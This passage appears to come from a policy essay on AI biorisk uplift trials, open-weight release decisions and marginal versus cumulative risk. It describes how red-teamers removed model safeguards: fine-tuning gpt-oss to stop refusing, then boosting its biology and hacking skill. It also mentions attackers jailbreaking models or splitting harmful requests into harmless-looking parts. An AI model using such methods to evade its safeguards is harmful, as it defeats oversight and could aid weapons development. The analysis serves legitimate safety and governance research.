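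Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, accused OpenAI of using the wrong statistical test. OpenAI had compared the groups separately on each task and each measure, and each added comparison raises the chance of getting a "significant" result by luck. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one such result is about 40%. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of ten would have to reach 0.5%.

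Marcus argued that this correction suits a search through many unrelated possibilities, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether access to the model makes people more accurate. A single test of overall accuracy would have answered it without any correction. He thought OpenAI had probably made an honest mistake, but one that understated the risk.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its report that the difference would have been significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy. An appendix says that a second kind of test gave the same result, but it also stresses that significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, not missed dangers. The main text adds that in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. That reasoning counts against a strict correction, and Marcus had the better argument on the main question.

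Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He compared the fact that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the AI group happened to have stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. He also noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 17% of the time.

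OpenAI tested participants' ability to collect and write down information, not their ability to carry out the work. A participant who made a mistake on an early step lost all the points for later ones, so, as Walsh pointed out, someone who missed only that step could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the main obstacle, partly because its staff found more dangerous material online than they had expected. The blogger 1a3orn had made much the same argument in 2023.

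### Expert-level tests and Anthropic's trial

By early 2025, models were doing better than specialists on some written tests. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. The experts could use any source except AI and colleagues. They averaged about 22%, because an answer counted only if it included every correct statement and no incorrect one. The model therefore knew more than most specialists with a search engine, but the test didn't measure how much a beginner could do with the model.

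For the report that accompanied Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The internet-only group averaged 25% (plus or minus 13), the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (plus or minus 11), and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (plus or minus 13). Anthropic reported that the Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and had been 1.53 for the older Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

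Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk and that a ratio of up to 2.8 would be acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but the company judged it too close to rule out danger. The size of the groups justifies that caution, because at the extremes of the margins the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3.

Results on other tests were mixed. Opus 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 on two long computer-based virology exercises, but on 33 questions about biological weapons it beat experts on only 17, one fewer than its predecessor. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards, including filters that block a narrow class of biological requests in real time, although it had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. Its policy required them unless it could show that the model was well below the danger threshold. This put the burden of proof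 on the developer, much as MIRI had proposed to NTIA a year earlier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that people performed at a "significantly greater" level with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models.

That September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the trial as an important update to RAND's result from an experiment of similar design. Models had improved, but the change in results cannot measure by how much, because so much else differed between the two experiments. RAND's teams included people with relevant biology experience and worked for weeks with chatbots that refused questions, whereas Anthropic's participants had two days and a model that did not refuse. Comparing Anthropic's own rounds is more informative because the task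 stayed the same. Across those rounds, the gain over the internet rose with the newer models.

Anthropic also measured success against a fixed baseline of what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. A new model therefore cannot lower the measured risk of the next one, although it could under NTIA's third condition.

### Questions at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Ten participants with no scientific background answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one longer task each, with or without AI. The models included o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and participants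 could check one model's answer against another's.

AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%.

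On one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology problem, participants did no better with AI, averaging 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the hardest part, which was finding it. If so, the result fits what Gopal and colleagues argued in 2023, that a model mainly spares people the work of finding and combining public information. But Zhang and colleagues had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help with the problem.

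Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, because almost 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. But benchmark questions are a weak test of filters built to block a narrow class of requests, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its stricter protections.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

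The published trials of hands-on laboratory work before 2026 were tiny. In 2024, Anthropic tested eight people on some basic procedures and saw no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for improvement. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten participants.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers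 switched off. They blocked AI for the internet-only group, including search engines' AI summaries. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Participants received goals but no instructions. The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was how many people would complete three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a model virus.

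Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI users did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without AI. That difference narrowly missed significance. It was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions, but this was one of several such comparisons, so the concern behind OpenAI's correction, that a significant result could be due to chance, does apply here.

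The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and nobody could reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

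The five successes without AI show that a few beginners could do this work in eight weeks with only a search engine and YouTube. The work was still much easier than a real attempt would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified parts of it and let participants do each task separately.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The trial's results are too imprecise to show whether AI helped, harmed or made no difference. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the three tasks as people without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate with the internet is 6.6%, the data are compatible with a rate with AI anywhere from about 1.6%, which would make AI a serious hindrance, to about 17%, which would mean that AI more than doubled the number of beginners who succeed.

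The interval is this wide because only nine people succeeded, so one or two people could change the result noticeably. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large nine times out of ten. Subject experts and professional-level forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

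At the internet group's success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual statistical conventions, reliably detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take around 320 people in each group.

The trial did show that very large effects are unlikely. If AI had let 40% of beginners complete the sequence, as the planners had thought possible, the effect would almost certainly have shown up in the results. RAND's and OpenAI's studies can be misread in the same way, since both were small.

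A large gain in laboratory success does not necessarily raise the risk of an outbreak by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI made people five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

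### From good answers to laboratory results

The two 2026 papers tested roughly the same generation of models on people with similarly little experience. AI more than tripled their accuracy on written tests at a computer, but in the laboratory the estimated gain on a typical task was about 40% and might have been zero. Written tests don't measure manual skill or the practical judgement that experienced people rarely write down. Ho and Berg (2025) had questioned the use of such tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.

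Hong and colleagues' records suggest that the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which must be exact. A specialist might have noticed these errors. AI users first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the right ones no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models helped them, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

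Some of the shortfall came from how people used the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so people were missing good answers because they asked badly or trusted their own judgement when they shouldn't have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. More practice might narrow this gap, though heavier users of AI in that trial were not measurably better at growing cells.

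The results on planning are harder to interpret. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 was for written plans, but it lies just inside the interval for the laboratory trial's main result, so the two trials don't contradict each other. The laboratory trial shows that a better plan does not automatically lead to a finished experiment, but it doesn't rule out a benefit of that size.

### By model generation

| Study | Models | Work | With AI and internet | With internet only |
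|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed, summer 2023 | Plans by 12 teams | 3.30 out of 9 | 3.52 out of 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, mid-2023 version | Written research tasks, 100 people | Experts 0.88 points higher out of 10, students 0.25 | Comparison group |
| Anthropic | A 2024 Claude model | Basic laboratory work, 8 people | No visible advantage | All did well |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Plans, groups of 8 to 10 | 63% | 25% |
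| Zhang and colleagues | Several, up to mid-2025 | Computer-based tasks, 57 people | About 17% | About 5% |
| Hong and colleagues | Several, mid-2025 | Laboratory work, 153 people | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The claim that the AI models of 2023 added little to internet search was a reasonable reading of thin evidence. RAND's study found no benefit, and OpenAI's data suggested a small one, mainly for experts using a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests. Neither study could rule out a moderate effect.

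The claim no longer holds for the best models of mid-2025 when people use them to answer questions or write plans. Zhang and colleagues' result is too large and too consistent across tasks to dismiss, and Anthropic's small trial supports it. On these written tasks, AI's advantage over the internet had grown roughly on the schedule Anthropic forecast in 2023.

The claim remains unproven for laboratory work by beginners. A modest benefit from the models tested is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely. Those models were well over a year old by December 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. They also studied only beginners. In OpenAI's study, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but only the experts had the version without refusals, so the difference could be due to expertise, the lack of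 refusals, or both.

### Closed models and the missing comparison

OpenAI, Anthropic, Zhang and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues named only closed models in these experiments, and RAND did not identify its two chatbots. The experiments therefore compare AI with search, and don't directly measure what someone gains from having a model's weights instead of access through a company's servers.

Several of the trials removed safeguards that a company would normally apply: OpenAI gave its experts a version of GPT-4 that answered everything, Anthropic used an unguarded Claude, and Hong and colleagues had the classifiers switched off. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so these results are rough, indirect evidence of what an equally capable open model would add to internet search, once such a model exists.

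To learn how much risk open weights add beyond that of a closed model, researchers would need another group using the same model with its normal safeguards. If that group did as well as people with the unguarded version, publishing the weights would add little to individual performance, though it might still increase the number of people who try. If the safeguards kept the model from helping, nearly all of the gain over search would count against open release. Marcus had raised this question in his criticism of OpenAI, writing that nobody knew whether open models without guardrails would be more useful to "bad actors" than commercial ones with them.

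The companies that publish weights had done little to test whether their models help people more than internet search does. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. It listed none for Meta, DeepSeek or the Chinese company Zhipu AI, all of which release open-weight models. The list is not a complete history, because it also omits OpenAI's GPT-4 study. In August 2025, OpenAI compared its open-weight gpt-oss with other models on biology, but those tests measured what the models could do and did not include a group of people using only search.

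## Release decisions in 2025 and the objection that small increases add up

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Its researchers had first compared the larger model with open and closed models that people could already use, and the results helped the company decide to go ahead with a release that it could not reverse. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed comparisons of this kind in February 2024, but mainly to judge the evidence for other people's warnings.

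### US policy after the executive order

No federal rule specified what OpenAI had to test or what result would be too dangerous. Three days after revoking Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that called for a plan to keep the United States ahead in AI. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, two weeks before gpt-oss came out. The plan described open models as useful to start-ups and researchers, and as a source of American influence if they became standard abroad. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and directed federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. A year earlier, NTIA had wanted to compare the risks of open models with thresholds. The plan gave it the job of encouraging smaller businesses to adopt them.

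The plan also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate leading models for national-security risks, and for federally funded institutions to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Screening limits access to materials, which critics of the 2023 warnings often considered a bigger obstacle than information. But the plan set no level of risk at which a developer should keep its weights private.

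That gap remained in 2026. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that NTIA and the UK AI Security Institute both regard restricting public release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it. Newer laws in California and the European Union mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risks, so companies still made the release decisions and chose the baseline.

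### A deliberately worsened gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. So they made such changes themselves and measured the result, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

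OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They did not publish the resulting models.

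The researchers wanted to estimate an upper limit on how dangerous the model could be made. If a well-funded team with OpenAI's own training methods cannot make it dangerous, a less capable attacker probably can't either. This inference depends on how close the team came to that limit, and the researchers list reasons they might have fallen short. Their training data was small and incomplete, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

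The changes mattered because the released model's refusals kept tests from measuring what it knew. On a test of long written answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat human experts' score of about 20%.

### The results against open and closed models

The open baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Qwen3 Thinking from Alibaba. The closed baseline was OpenAI's own o3. The researchers used a version of o3 without refusals for biology and the public version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for cybersecurity. They did not compare against open models in cybersecurity.

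| Test | Worsened gpt-oss against o3 | Worsened gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
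| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Cybersecurity training made almost no difference. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly for general reasons, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

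Zhang reports that o3 scored 1.2 points higher than gpt-oss on practical biological knowledge, whereas OpenAI's researchers write that the worsened version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3. The two figures may describe different versions of gpt-oss. Neither gap means much, because some of the tests have margins of error several points wide.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already possible. They called the marginal risk "small" and the results "noisy". They wrote that their study was not a final judgement on the risk of release, for which OpenAI also considered other evidence.

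"Small" fairly describes the average increases, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model and tested the other open models as they were. An attacker could fine-tune those to be more dangerous too, so gpt-oss's true lead over them was probably smaller than measured. But its clearest lead was on troubleshooting, where experts had written the questions around procedures that are not available online. Those questions are closer to practical laboratory work than most written tests are.

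Models with equal scores can also differ in how many people use them. The researchers acknowledge that they left out factors such as how easy a model is to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre processor, while DeepSeek R1 has more than five times as many parameters and needs several. If two models give equally useful answers but far more people can run one of them, its release can still increase the number of attempts.

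### Why o3 without refusals is a demanding baseline

A closed model performs better on harmful tasks when it doesn't refuse them, so an open model has to be more capable to beat it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open model modified to be more harmful completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks. The closed model completes 65 without refusals, but only 30 in the public version, which has refusals, monitoring and account bans. The open model then completes 5 fewer tasks than the closed model without refusals, but 30 more than the public version.

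This baseline therefore makes it harder to show that a release adds risk, which favors a developer that wants to publish. OpenAI's researchers justified it by arguing that attackers can jailbreak o3 or split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. They described the unguarded o3 as an upper bound on what such people could achieve. Real misusers of the public o3 would usually achieve less, so the comparison gives a lower bound on the marginal risk and can't establish that open weights add nothing over API access. A cautious developer would also want to know the largest plausible marginal risk.

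The comparison does make sense as a way to check gpt-oss against an absolute threshold. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" biological capability, the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the worsened gpt-oss does no better than o3 does without refusals, it is probably below that level too. Refusals would only hide the knowledge that OpenAI wanted to measure here. So o3 served partly as a reference point for the threshold, although the study presents it as one side of a comparison.

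OpenAI could have chosen an even stronger baseline. In July 2025 it had begun treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. Against that baseline, gpt-oss would presumably have seemed even safer, although the model itself would have been the same.

### Company policies and rivals' releases

At least 12 companies had published policies for managing severe AI risks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all let other developers' models affect their decisions, but under different conditions.

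The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI summarised this policy in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, where a sentence ending "we may adjust our requirements" is immediately followed by one giving the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the first of these sentences.

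Those conditions are weaker than they look if the rival has published weights. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so almost any safeguards OpenAI keeps would be more protective. The main restraint is then OpenAI's judgement about overall risk, which it makes taking the rival's model as given. The framework's test for High biological capability instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release therefore doesn't affect whether OpenAI's model is rated High, though it can affect how OpenAI responds to that rating.

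In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds at the start of September.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommends its precautions to the whole industry. Google wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This gives Google more discretion than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because it doesn't require a confirmed release by a rival or a promise to remain more protective.

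Meta compared models with the most advanced ones when deciding which to assess. Its *Frontier AI Framework* applied to future models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so it didn't cover less advanced models, however capable they were. The framework's most serious category was for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and whether a model does so also depends on what other tools can do. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

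Meta's recent plans use similar reasoning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources in April who said that before publishing versions of its new models, Meta wanted to ensure they didn't add "new levels of safety risk". Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, and that Mark Zuckerberg presented open models as a way to challenge Chinese ones.

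Anthropic changed its position the most. It had promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did, though it reserved the right to revise this promise if they did not follow. It dropped the promise in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, but added that this situation had not yet arisen.

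Anthropic also made it harder to rely on marginal-risk arguments without saying so. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on such an argument to continue, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the assessment, in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause contains no such promise.

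In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, analysts at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If each company cites the others to justify relaxing its safeguards, many small steps can add up to a large decline. A company that regrets relaxing its safeguards can tighten them again on a closed model, but not on weights it has already published.

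### Five releases, one point each

OpenAI's researchers ended their study by urging developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or Critical levels "without any clear step change improvements". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues repeated the objection in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing that small increases from successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk, even if each one seems acceptable.

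Suppose people succeeded in 4% of their attempts at some harmful task in 2023. Developers then publish five open-weight models, each raising the success rate by 1 percentage point. A regulator allows any release that raises the success rate by no more than 2 points over the best open model already available.

| | Success rate | Increase over predecessor | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 level | 4% | – | – |
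| Release 1 | 5% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Release 2 | 6% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Release 3 | 7% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Release 4 | 8% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Release 5 | 9% | 1 point | 5 points |

Every release passes with room to spare, yet the final rate is 5 points above the 2023 level. At 10,000 attempts a year, successes rise from 400 to 900. If $r_0$ is the rate in 2023 and $r_n$ the rate after release $n$, then

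$$r_n - r_0 = (r_1 - r_0) + (r_2 - r_1) + \dots + (r_n - r_{n-1}).$$

The regulator's rule limits the increase from each release to 2 points but doesn't limit the number of releases, so after $n$ releases the total increase can be as large as $2n$ points. The rule would have stopped a single release that went from 4% to 9%, but developers can get to 9% by releasing more often and improving less each time. They can do this without intending to get around the rule, since frequent small updates are normal in the industry.

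Growth by a constant percentage is less noticeable at first and worse later. If the success rate starts at 4% and each release multiplies it by 1.2, the first release adds only 0.8 points, but after five releases the rate is about 10%.

Small increases are also the hardest to measure. By the usual statistical conventions, telling a 5% success rate from a 4% one takes about 6,700 people in each group of an uplift study, while telling 9% from 4% takes about 380. If five releases in a row each raised the rate by one percentage point, from 4% to 9%, a regulator running studies with 500 people per group would usually find no significant difference between each release and the one before it. The regulator would probably detect the total increase if it compared the last release with the 2023 baseline.

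### Fixed and moving baselines

The regulator in the example and NTIA's third condition both use a moving baseline, which rises with every release. A fixed baseline stays at a chosen date. Anthropic, for example, uses a 2023 baseline for biological weapons.

With a fixed baseline and a limit of 3 points, the regulator would allow the first three releases and stop the fourth. That answers the accumulation objection but creates a different problem. Suppose the fourth and fifth models are released in another country anyway, and a domestic developer then wants to publish a model with a success rate of 8%. The model would fail the test because its rate is 4 points above the 2023 level, even though people can already download one with a rate of 9%. Withholding the new model would prevent little harm and deprive people of its benefits.

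A fixed baseline is also hard to maintain. Researchers cannot recreate the internet of 2023, now that search engines include AI. The same model may enable less harm than it would have in 2023 if DNA suppliers introduce better screening, or more if they drop it. A regulator would have to decide whether such changes count towards the limit.

A regulator can use the moving baseline to estimate how much harm it can prevent by stopping the next release, and the fixed one to see how far risk has risen since a chosen date. If it uses only the moving baseline, it could approve every release without ever learning that total risk had more than doubled.

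A baseline set by closed models can also rise, and in cybersecurity it has risen a lot. In OpenAI's 2025 study, o3 could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 2026 its new Astra model could, if given suitable tools and access, discover unreported flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. An open model could now be far more dangerous than gpt-oss and still be less capable than the best closed model. Being behind the best closed model offered some reassurance in 2025 because o3 itself was below High, but it offers much less now.

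### When an equal is already public

Developers have a good reply to the objection that small increases add up. Withholding one model changes little once equally capable models are public. If someone has already published a model that gives people a 9% success rate, keeping a similar one private prevents almost nothing, whatever the rate was in 2023.

The reply applies only when an equally capable open model is already available. It doesn't cover the five models in the example, each of which was the most capable open model when it came out and added 100 successes a year at 10,000 attempts. The reply fits gpt-oss fairly well, because OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the released version's level on most of the biology tests. It fits less well on laboratory troubleshooting, where gpt-oss led other open models even before the malicious fine-tuning.

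Developers often make a looser version of the argument, that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. If the equal to release 5 arrives six months later, withholding release 5 prevents about 50 successes in the example and gives defenders those six months to prepare. Whether that justifies the lost benefits depends on the harm, since preventing fifty attacks on hospitals matters more than preventing fifty fraudulent letters.

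The argument also treats other developers' plans as fixed, but developers watch one another closely. Zuckerberg cited Chinese open models in support of Meta's plans, and OpenAI used three of them as baselines for gpt-oss. If five developers each publish because they expect the others to, all of their expectations turn out to be correct. But if they had all agreed to stop after release 1, the success rate would have stayed at 5%. The reply is therefore much stronger for a single developer with little influence than for a group of developers or a government that can make rules for many of them.

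National governments are somewhere in between. Suppose that releases 2 and 4 come from American companies and the other three from Chinese ones. If Washington blocks releases 2 and 4 and the Chinese developers don't change their plans, the success rate still reaches 9%, in three steps instead of five, and Americans have two fewer models of their own. A US restriction would lower the final level only if it influenced Chinese releases, perhaps through an agreement or because Chinese developers build on American weights. In its 2025 plan, the White House implicitly bet that a restriction would not have that influence.

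Even where the reply holds, somebody still has to deal with a 9% success rate, through screening, policing or better software.

### Proposals from 2026

Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as one possible approach and call it "complex in practice" because the effects of a release depend heavily on circumstances. Several proposals in 2026 tried to fix the method.

The most complete proposal came from Tse and colleagues, at the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, but also direct experience of the decisions involved. Tse and colleagues want developers to run two kinds of test before publishing a model's weights: worst-case tests of altered versions, and marginal tests that measure the risk the model adds beyond existing tools and closed models. They also want developers to retest the affected parts after any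 material change, such as a change in training methods or in the software tools available to the model.

They then sort models into zones. In the green zone, even modified versions pose a broadly acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. A model in the red zone stays unpublished until the developer has re-evaluated it. Because developers can't ban users of an open model or monitor its use, it should enter a more dangerous zone at a lower level of capability than a closed model.

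Tse and colleagues also accept the accumulation objection. They ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release, but they set no limit on the total increase. Their proposal also undermines this review by matching the intensity of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models, with only light measures for releases well below them. Now that OpenAI's best closed model has Critical cyber capabilities, models "well below" it can include some that deserve thorough testing. The framework's absolute red lines could still identify such a model as too dangerous to release, but only if the developer tests it thoroughly enough to find that it has crossed one.

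Another weakness, according to Zhang, is that developers often fail to say whom they are worried about. Zhang wants them to describe the attacker before testing, as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's gpt-oss study comes close on several of these by specifying a skilled attacker with a large computing budget, but it omits how long the attacker has. Without such details, two companies can both report a small marginal risk and mean different things. Zhang adds that marginal comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

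Casper and colleagues focus on missing technical tools and list 16 unsolved problems, including how to make safeguards survive tampering. They write that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it burdensome. Removing dangerous material from the training data looks more promising than teaching a finished model to forget it. Bengio and colleagues report that this filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added later. But OpenAI had filtered biological data from gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its biology scores. Casper and colleagues suspect that the result depends on how the filtering is done, because removing whole fields of science seems to work better than removing narrow topics. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it receives later, for instance through a web search.

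Casper and colleagues also want better ways to trace modified models and study how people use them. This could help show how many people attempt misuse, which capability tests don't measure. Researchers can count downloads, look for altered copies on hosting sites and try to identify which model produced harmful material.

No one is still responsible for tracking the total increase in risk. A developer can test its own model against the previous one, but detecting a gradual rise requires applying the same tests to every major open release for years, including those from competitors and foreign companies. The American and British AI institutes are better placed to do this than any developer. They would need to keep some tests unchanged even as newer ones become more informative, and decide in advance how large an increase since the starting date would require a response.

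## GLM-5.3 and the comparison for cyberattacks in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at breaking into software. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reported that only selected organisations could use it, for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that built working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues had used automated discovery of software flaws as their example of a low marginal risk, and GLM-5.3 is a good reason to re-examine that example.

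### From restricted access to a public download

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated exploits without human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do what an attacker wants, and writing one for well-protected software usually takes specialist skill. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start, according to its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*.

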